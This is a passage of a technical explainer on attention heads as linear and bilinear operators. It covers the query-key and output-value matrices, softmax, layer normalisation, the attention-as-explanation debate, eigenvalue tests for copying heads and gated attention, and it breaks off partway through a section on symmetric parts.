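# Attention heads as linear and bilinear operators: the query-key and output-value decomposition and the role of softmax

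## How an attention head computes its output

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, that moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the head computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the position's own vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and its formula for a head has changed little since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rearranged the formula so that it consists mostly of two matrices, one that scores pairs of positions and one that transforms the information moved between them. The head turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax.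 No matrix can represent softmax, so the value of the rearrangement depends on how much of a head's behaviour comes from that function.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. "The quick brown fox" becomes four tokens, one for each word, with "The" numbered 464 and "fox" numbered 21831. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and processes at most 1,024 at a time. Its embedding matrix, $W_E$, has a column of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the column for each token it receives. It then adds to that column a vector that depends only on the token's position in the text.

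The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector $x_i$ that the model keeps at each position $i$. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks), and every layer reads the residual stream and adds its output back in. The stream's final value is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' outputs. An unembedding matrix, $W_U$, then turns each final vector into 50,257 numbers called logits, one for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability. Because MLP layers process each position separately, a word early in the text can affect a later prediction only through attention heads.

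### One head, step by step

The smallest GPT-2 has twelve heads in each attention layer. Each has four weight matrices, which stay the same for every text once training ends. Three of them multiply the residual stream at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The results are the query, the key and the value of position $i$, each a vector of only 64 numbers. The head then gives every pair of positions an attention score, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the head dimension:

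$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^T k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ because they suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, nearly vanish. They noted that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_\text{head}$. With 64 dimensions, a typical score would then be about 8 in size, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ brings it back to about 1.

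A model that predicts the next token must not draw on tokens that come later, so a causal mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$. Softmax then turns the scores of each query into attention weights, which are never negative and sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0. The full grid of weights, with one row for each query position, is the attention pattern $A$. The head uses each row to take a weighted sum of values, and its fourth matrix brings that sum back to the width of the residual stream:

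$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i.$$

The layer adds $h_i$ to $x_i$, and the head's work is done. The shapes, for a text of $n$ tokens, are these:

| Object | Shape | Smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $W_E$ | $d_\text{model} \times n_\text{vocab}$ | 768 × 50,257 |
| Residual stream $x_i$, head output $h_i$ | $d_\text{model}$ | 768 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{model}$ | 64 × 768 |
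| $q_i$, $k_i$, $v_i$, $r_i$ | $d_\text{head}$ | 64 |
| Scores, attention pattern $A$ | $n \times n$ | up to 1,024 × 1,024 |
| $W_O$ | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ | 768 × 64 |
| Unembedding $W_U$ | $n_\text{vocab} \times d_\text{model}$ | 50,257 × 768 |

A small example has three positions with residual vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a head of dimension 1 with weights $W_Q = (1\;\;0)$, $W_K = (2\;\;1)$, $W_V = (1\;\;{-1})$ and $W_O = (0\;\;2)^T$. The query at the third position is 1. The three keys are 2, 1 and 3, so the scores are also 2, 1 and 3, and softmax gives weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The values are 1, −1 and 0. Their weighted sum is about 0.15, so the head's output is about (0, 0.31), and the residual stream at the third position goes from (1, 1) to about (1, 1.31). The third position gets the largest weight but contributes nothing to the output because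 its value is 0.

Textbooks usually write this computation as $\text{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices. The layer then joins the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the layer's output is the same if we cut the large matrix into one block $W_O$ per head, multiply each head's result by its own block, and add up the products. The joined version runs faster, but the separate version makes it clear that the heads of a layer work independently, so researchers can study them one at a time.

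Current models still compute attention this way, with some changes. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, notes how similar they still are to GPT-2. Most now encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position, and many let several heads share keys and values. In the model that *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes, 16 query heads share 4 key-value heads. Sizes remain comparable in small research models. The smallest one in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has a residual stream of 1,024 numbers and 16 heads of dimension 64. Some models differ more and use softmax attention in only a minority of layers. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models place three layers of a different kind, called Gated DeltaNet, before each layer of full attention, so a description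 of softmax heads applies to only one in four of their layers.

### Linear maps and bilinear forms

A function is linear if scaling or adding its inputs scales or adds its outputs in the same way: $f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y)$. Multiplication by a matrix is a linear map. For example, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), so it sends (10, 0) to (20, 10). Applying two linear maps in sequence gives another linear map, so the value and output steps of a head can be combined into the single matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.

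A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns a number, $x^T B y$. It is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. For one-dimensional vectors, an example is $f(x, y) = 3xy$. Doubling the first argument doubles the result, from $f(2, 5) = 30$ to $f(4, 5) = 60$. Doubling both arguments gives $f(4, 10) = 120$, four times the original result, so $f$ is not linear in the pair $(x, y)$. Attention scores are bilinear because $q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, where the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the matrix of the form. Queries and keys come from the same residual stream, so doubling every vector in the stream quadruples every score.

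The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For example, $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ has rank 1, since all its outputs are multiples of (1, 2). In the smallest GPT-2, $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are both 768 × 768, but each is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64.

An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ doubles (1, 0) and flips (0, 1), so its eigenvalues are 2 and −1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, regardless of the outputs' direction. Every matrix is equivalent to a rotation or reflection, then a scaling along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The scaling factors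 are the singular values, and the number of nonzero ones equals the rank. A matrix can have a nonzero singular value even when all its eigenvalues are 0. For example, $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ sends (0, 1) to (3, 0) and has singular values 3 and 0, but both its eigenvalues are 0. A head with such an output-value map would move information from one direction to another, but this could not be detected from its eigenvalues.

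### The steps that are not linear

A network made only of linear maps is equivalent to a single matrix, which can be computed from the weights before any input arrives. Taylor explains that a nonlinear function prevents this because its inputs must be computed first. Transformers have nonlinear functions in the softmax of each head, in the MLP layers and in layer normalisation.

Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, so each attention weight depends on every score in its row. A head would be nonlinear even without softmax, because its output multiplies weights by values and both are computed from the residual stream. If the raw scores served as weights, doubling the residual stream would multiply the output by eight.

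The MLP layer has its nonlinearity between two matrix multiplications. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother curve of similar shape. A common choice today is SwiGLU, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* writes as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_\text{down}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_\text{gate}\,x) \odot W_\text{up}\,x\,],$$

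where SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer by the count of Elhage and colleagues, who left them out of the models they analysed because they had made little progress in understanding them.

Layer normalisation acts on the residual stream each time a layer reads it, to keep the numbers at a steady scale. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a trained weight $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ to each entry:

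$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Most of this is linear in disguise. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix $C$, and weighting the entries is multiplication by a diagonal matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)$. If the next step multiplies by $W$, then

$$W\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C\big)\,x + W\beta.$$

The bracket is a fixed matrix and $W\beta$ is a fixed vector, so an analyst can compute both once and use them in place of the original weights. The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ must still be computed for each input, and it makes the normalisation nonlinear. For example, the vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it normalises to (1, −1). Its double, (6, 2), also normalises to (1, −1), whereas a linear map would have doubled the output. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean but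 still divides by a factor that depends on the input. The model in *OPEN-1B* also normalises each query and key before the dot product, so its scores are not strictly bilinear even before softmax.

The leftover division only rescales each position by one number, and researchers often record that number on one run and treat it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this introduces. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they estimated each GPT-2 Small head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token, with the recorded scale held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, let the scale adjust, and took the difference in the logit as the true direct effect. On average, the estimates were off by about 49% of the size of the true effects.

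That is a large error for an approximation that many analyses make in passing. But trained models seem to depend on the division more than language modelling requires. Baroni and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation layer after another, fine-tuning GPT-2 as they went (removing all of them at once broke the model). The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with a prediction loss of 2.399 on filtered test text, compared with 2.374 for the original. On unfiltered text, it was so overconfident about a few sequences that they greatly increased its average loss. In the small model without normalisation, the error in the heads' direct effects fell to zero. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if one internal value changed, became no more accurate, which suggests that its errors come mainly from the other nonlinearities,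 including softmax.

### Where the operator view comes from

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to reverse-engineer transformers from their weights. They began with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and left biases and layer normalisation out of the equations. In their notation a head is $A \otimes W_O W_V$. The attention pattern $A$ mixes positions, and the matrix product $W_O W_V$ acts on the vector at each position. For a given attention pattern, the two operations can be applied in either order. They wrote that most of the mathematics was not new, and named *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) as the most striking precedent. They thought their contribution was to use the mathematics for interpretability, and the field adopted it. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still introduces attention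 through "QK circuits" and "OV circuits", Elhage and colleagues' names for the parts of a head that score positions and move information between them.

Dong and colleagues had a different purpose. They proved that a network of attention layers alone, with no residual stream and no MLPs, drives the vectors at all positions towards the same value extremely fast as layers are added. For the proof they wrote the network's output as a sum over paths, where a path picks one head in each layer. Apart from a constant bias, each path contributes

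$$P_\text{path}\, X\, W_\text{path},$$

where $X$ holds the input vectors as rows, $P_\text{path}$ is a product of attention patterns and $W_\text{path}$ is a product of value and output weights. $W_\text{path}$ is the same for every text. $P_\text{path}$ changes with the text, and each pattern in it has come through a softmax.

The weights alone are therefore enough to compute all of $W_\text{path}$, but they give only the rule that produces the scores, not the attention patterns themselves. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns held fixed. The logits of their toy models then become a linear function of the tokens. This function applies only to the text that supplied the patterns, and it leaves out how the model computed them. How much one can learn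 about a head without its softmax remained an open question.

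## The output-value map: what a head moves

A head's value and output weights are the same for every text, so one can study this half of the head without running the model. The head's output at position $i$ is $W_O r_i$, where $r_i$ is the weighted sum of the values. Writing each value as $W_V x_j$ gives

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

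The middle step uses only the linearity of $W_O$, which can multiply each term of the sum instead of the total. Position $j$ therefore supplies the vector $W_{OV} x_j$, and the attention weight scales it. The vector is the same whichever later position receives it. (In a model with layer normalisation, $x_j$ here means the normalised vector. Papers that store vectors as rows write the same map as $W_V W_O$.)

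### One matrix for positions, one for vectors

Elhage and colleagues wrote the three steps of computing values, mixing them and projecting the result as a product:

$$h = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \text{Id})\,(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\; x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\; x.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product. To form $A \otimes W$, replace each entry $A_{ij}$ of the first matrix with the block $A_{ij} W$. With three positions and a causal mask, the result is

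$$A \otimes W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} W_{OV} & 0 & 0 \\ A_{21} W_{OV} & A_{22} W_{OV} & 0 \\ A_{31} W_{OV} & A_{32} W_{OV} & A_{33} W_{OV} \end{pmatrix},$$

and it multiplies the residual vectors $x_1, x_2, x_3$ stacked in one tall column. The three factors collapse into one because $(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = PR \otimes QS$.

The small head from the previous section had $W_V = (1\;\;{-1})$ and $W_O = (0\;\;2)^T$, so

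$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output-value map sends the three residual vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (0, 2), (0, −2) and (0, 0). With weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, the output at the third position is about (0, 0.31), as before. If the first vector is doubled to (2, 0) and the attention weights stay the same, the first position's contribution doubles and the output becomes about (0, 0.80). But in the real head the first key also doubles, from 2 to 4, which changes the weights to about 0.71, 0.04 and 0.26 and the output to about (0, 2.75). The head is exactly linear in the attended vectors when $A$ is fixed, but it can be far from linear when $A$ changes with them.

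Many models add a bias $b_V$ to each value. The attention weights in each row sum to 1, so the bias only adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, to the output at every position.

### Why only the product has meaning

Take any invertible matrix $R$ of size $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{head}$, and replace $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$. The product is unchanged:

$$(W_O R^{-1})(R W_V) = W_O W_V.$$

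*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states this as a lemma and concludes that only the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be identified from the head's output. In the small example, $R = 2$ turns the values 1, −1 and 0 into 2, −2 and 0 and halves $W_O$, so the head's output stays the same. In the smallest GPT-2, $R$ has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ free entries, so 4,096 of the 98,304 numbers in a head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be set by convention. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which studies when two trained transformers are equivalent, therefore uses the products, rather than the separate factors, as the canonical description of a head.

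The individual coordinates of a value vector have no fixed meaning, because one can rotate all 64 of them without changing the model. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls this side of the head the opaque half, since anyone can plot and inspect an attention pattern, but nothing ties a coordinate of a value vector to a concept a person could name.

The product $W_{OV}$ has rank at most 64 because each of its factors does. It therefore maps at least 704 independent directions in the attended position's residual stream to zero, and the head's output always lies within a fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

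### Attention weight and influence

An attention weight is only one factor of a contribution. The other is the vector $W_{OV} x_j$, which in the small example was zero at the position with the largest weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution, including any value bias:

$$\big\| A_{ij}\,(W_{OV}\, x_j + W_O b_V) \big\|.$$

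The length of the value vector itself would be a poor substitute, since it depends on the arbitrary choice of $R$.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each BERT input contains separator tokens that mark where one paragraph ends. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that these tokens receive very large attention weights, but that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors moved from the separators are short. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the attention weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The large weights and short vectors largely cancel, so a head can attend to a separator when there is nothing useful to move. Researchers call such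 a position an attention sink.

Common words showed a similar pattern. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of words like "the" mainly through the output-value map, so a plot of attention weights cannot show the reduction.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and used attention to guess which German word corresponds to which English one. Measured against human alignments, guesses from attention weights in the best layer had an error rate of 29.8%, and guesses from contribution lengths had 25.0%. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The lengths are therefore more informative than the weights, at least for this task, but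 they don't capture direction. Two long contributions can point opposite ways and cancel, and a long one can lie in a direction that no later layer uses.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The year before, researchers had argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers and question-answering models. Most of these had a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

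Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01, and they often found weights that differed almost as much as two distributions can. There were exceptions, such as when a model had detected diabetes in a patient's hospital notes. Changing the weights then did change the answer, probably because it depends on only a few words.

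Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because the trained model computes its weights from the text and no model had produced the alternatives. They also argued that a valid explanation need not be the only one. On some of the datasets, attention was barely needed. With uniform weights, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so such a dataset cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything.

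Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention far from the original. They succeeded, though the attention could not move as far as in the text-by-text search. To compare the new weights with the old, they imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the imitating models' adversarial weights. The original weights therefore carry information about which words matter, though on one medical dataset the adversarial weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also conceded that anyone seeking the one faithful account of a prediction should be wary of attention weights.

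Some algebra shows why both sets of results can be right. In a binary classifier of this kind, the prediction depends on $\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $\theta$ a trained vector. Setting $c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ turns this into

$$\sum_t \alpha_t c_t .$$

The numbers $c_t$ correspond to $W_{OV} x_j$ in a transformer head. To keep the prediction the same, new weights must satisfy two equations, one that preserves this sum and one that makes the weights add up to 1. An average film review has 179 tokens, so many sets of weights satisfy both. If the recurrent network has spread the same evidence over all its hidden states, the $c_t$ are nearly equal and changing the weights barely affects the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this, since the correlation on film reviews rose to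 about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a network that does not mix words. A transformer also mixes words, because by the later layers the residual stream at one position contains information from many others. A large weight there identifies a position, but the word at that position may have little to do with what the head moves.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and took a middle position, concluding that attention predicts importance, but noisily. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which analyzes the question mathematically, points out that the evidence on all sides was mainly experimental. Much of it also came from recurrent networks. For transformers, the formula for $h_i$ at least shows that a weight without its vector cannot measure influence.

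### From attended token to predicted token

The output-value map takes one residual vector to another, and neither is easy to read. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues made it readable by multiplying it out to the vocabulary on both sides:

$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E.$$

The column of $M$ for a token lists how much the head would raise or lower each possible next token's logit if it gave that token its full attention. Apart from the scaling in layer normalisation, this is exact in the toy models, which add position information only to queries and keys, so that values depend on the token alone. In deeper models, other layers change both the head's input and the effect of its output, and $M$ describes only the direct path from token to logits. With GPT-2's vocabulary the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers usually look for the largest ones.

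The entries also show a limitation of the head. Suppose it attends to "keep" and has learned to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The column for "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay", whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind in their models' weights. Another head could correct them, but a single head cannot, because $W_{OV}$ does not take the receiving position as input.

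### Testing whether a head copies

Much of what these heads did was copying, meaning that a head raised the logit of the token it attended to, or of a close relative. For instance, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space the name splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attended back to " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of $M$ to detect copying without reading billions of entries.

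If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is a positive real number, then attending to the mixture of tokens $v$ raises the logits of the same mixture. If $\lambda$ is negative, attending to the mixture lowers them. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries. For example, singular nouns might have entries of one sign and plural nouns entries of the other, so that with a positive eigenvalue, attending to either group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's. A random matrix is expected to have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, and the heads showed this pattern before training. A head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is therefore unlikely to have got them by chance.

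The test can be run using the eigenvalues of a 64 × 64 matrix instead of the 50,257 × 50,257 matrix $M$. Let $M = PQ$, where $P = W_U W_O$ and $Q = W_V W_E$, so that $QP$ is 64 × 64. If $PQv = \lambda v$, then multiplying by $Q$ gives $QP(Qv) = \lambda (Qv)$, so every nonzero eigenvalue of $PQ$ is also an eigenvalue of $QP$, and the same argument works in reverse.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 came out as significantly copying, in agreement with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the weights by eye. They warned, however, that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and

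$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 2, with eigenvector (3, −2), and 1, with eigenvector (1, −1), so the head passes the test. But the head raises the logit of $a$ and lowers the logit of $b$ whichever token it attends to. The second column shows that attending to $b$ changes these logits by 3 and −1, and the entries in the first column, for attending to $a$, have the same signs.

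The two eigenvectors are almost parallel, about 11 degrees apart. Token $b$ is the vector (0, 1), which equals (3, −2) − 3(1, −1), a small difference between two much longer vectors. $M$ doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged, so they no longer cancel as before. The result is (6, −4) − (3, −3) = (3, −1), whose negative second entry means that $b$ lowers its own logit. Nothing in training makes $M$ symmetric. If it were, its eigenvectors would be perpendicular, and with only positive eigenvalues every token would raise its own logit.

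The eigenvalues do determine the average effect of a token on its own logit. Each diagonal entry of $M$ is one token's effect on its own logit, and the eigenvalues sum to the trace, which is the sum of those entries. In the example, the diagonal entries 4 and −1 and the eigenvalues 2 and 1 both sum to 3. Elhage and colleagues also tried inspecting the diagonal directly and counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. They found that these measures agreed with the eigenvalues, but regarded none of the three as a complete definition of copying. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, a looser kind of copying that tests on single tokens would not capture.

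### Shared values and output gates

In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values, but each has its own output matrix, so head $h$ in group $g$ has the map $W_O^h W_V^g$. All heads in the group therefore read the same small subspace at the attended position, though they differ in which positions they attend to and in what they write. Sharing also leaves less freedom to change the factors without changing the function. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, two sets of value and output weights that compute the same function differ by one invertible matrix per group. In the simple case of rescaling, all heads in a group must share the scaling factor, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

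Sharing may also concentrate a behaviour in fewer places. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disabled heads one by one in Qwen2.5 models, which share values, and in Pythia models, which do not. One task was completing sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". Disabling a single head was enough to do 80% of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, while Pythia models required disabling two to five. The comparison is limited because the two families also differ in training data and recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and because removing one shared value head in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 disables six query heads at once.

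Grouped-query attention leaves each head with a fixed $W_{OV}$. Output gates can take it away. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, started from the observation that $W_V$ and $W_O$ merge into a single low-rank linear map, and thought that a nonlinearity between them would make the layer more expressive. Their best variant multiplies each coordinate of the weighted sum $r_i$ by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the residual stream at the query position:

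$$h_i = W_O\,\big(g_i \odot r_i\big) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; W_O\, \text{diag}(g_i)\, W_V\; x_j, \qquad g_i = \text{sigmoid}(W_g x_i).$$

The matrix between $A_{ij}$ and $x_j$ now depends on $i$, so the head no longer has the form $A \otimes W_{OV}$. In principle, one such head could attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", writing "mind" at "in" and "bay" at "at". The output is not linear in $x_i$ even when the attention pattern is fixed, because $x_i$ is itself one of the attended vectors. We also can no longer insert an arbitrary $R$, because the gate acts on individual coordinates and a rotation would mix them.

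Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants. Those below have 15 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Gate | Map applied to $x_j$ | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $W_O W_V$ | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Per coordinate, same for all inputs | $W_O\,\text{diag}(g)\,W_V$ | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| One number per head, from $x_i$ | $g_i\, W_O W_V$ | 5.792 | 7.3% |
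| Per coordinate, from $x_i$ | $W_O\,\text{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$ | 5.761 | 4.8% |

Qiu and colleagues attributed part of the gain to the added nonlinearity, and the fact that a gate placed after $W_O$ hardly helped (6.017) supports this. But the table only partly fits that explanation. A gate that is the same for all inputs can be absorbed into $W_O$, so it adds no nonlinearity and no new functions, yet it gave about 40% of the improvement, presumably by making training easier. The gate with one number per head gave almost 90%, and it only rescales $W_{OV}$. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from being able to reduce a head's output at individual positions. The last column fits this reading, since a head that can close its gate has less need of an attention sink.

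The gate does not change the attention weights, as Raschka notes in *gated attention*, so a plot of the weights does not show whether the gate has suppressed the result. Arcee's open-weight Trinity models use gates of this kind, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and so do the full-attention layers of recent Qwen hybrids. With coordinate-wise gates, a head's linear map varies with the query position, so it can be treated as fixed only at a single position where the gate's values have been recorded. Surveys such as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still describe a head as applying one fixed linear map to whatever it attends to.

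## The query-key form: how a head scores pairs of positions

A head's query and key weights combine into one matrix, just as its value and output weights do, and this matrix gives every attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The small head from the earlier sections had $W_Q = (1\;\;0)$ and $W_K = (2\;\;1)$, so

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

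At the third position, where the residual vector is (1, 1), $x_3^T W_{QK}$ is (2, 1). Its dot products with the three residual vectors are 2, 1 and 3, the same scores as before. As with the output-value map, the scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so replacing $W_Q$ with $R W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(R^{-1})^T W_K$, for any invertible $R$, does not change them.

### A score is a sum over pairs of parts

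Because the residual stream is a sum, we can write $x_i = \sum_a p_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b r_b$ and multiply out the score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} \sum_a \sum_b p_a^T\, W_{QK}\, r_b.$$

In the small head, the third position's score with itself is 3. Splitting its vector (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) on both the query and key sides gives four terms, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The largest term, 2, comes from pairing (1, 0) with itself.

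The number of terms grows quickly. When a head in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 reads the residual stream, each position holds a token embedding, a position embedding and the outputs of 132 heads and 11 MLP layers. That makes 145 parts per position and 21,025 pairs of parts per score, even with the layer normalisation scale held fixed. The parts can also be learned features, as in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

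### What the rank limit rules out

Because $W_{QK}$ has rank at most 64 in the smallest GPT-2, a head's scores depend on at most 64 of the 768 directions at the query position and at most 64 at the key position. If two positions differ only in the other directions, the head gives them the same score.

A head whose dimension is smaller than that of its inputs cannot compute the plain dot product $x^T y$, a natural measure of similarity between two vectors, because the dot product's matrix is the identity, which has full rank. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters on a regression task. The model receives vectors $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, each followed by its dot product with a hidden vector $w$, and must predict the product for a new vector. Six-layer transformers with eight heads per layer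 failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. Adding heads does not easily make up for a small head dimension. Amsel and colleagues had shown in 2024 that one full-rank head can do much better on this task than several low-rank heads in a model of the same size.

Kuang and colleagues replaced the low-rank product with matrices that have high rank but few parameters, and these outperformed standard attention on the regression task at every compute budget. The inputs in that task are random vectors, which, unlike text, cannot be compressed. For language modelling, they instead used more dimensions to score nearby pairs of tokens than distant pairs. This also improved on standard attention, but it is evidence more about distance than about rank.

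### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

If two positions swap roles, so that the query becomes the key, the score usually changes. To see how, we can split $W_{QK}$ into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $T$. There is only one way to do this:

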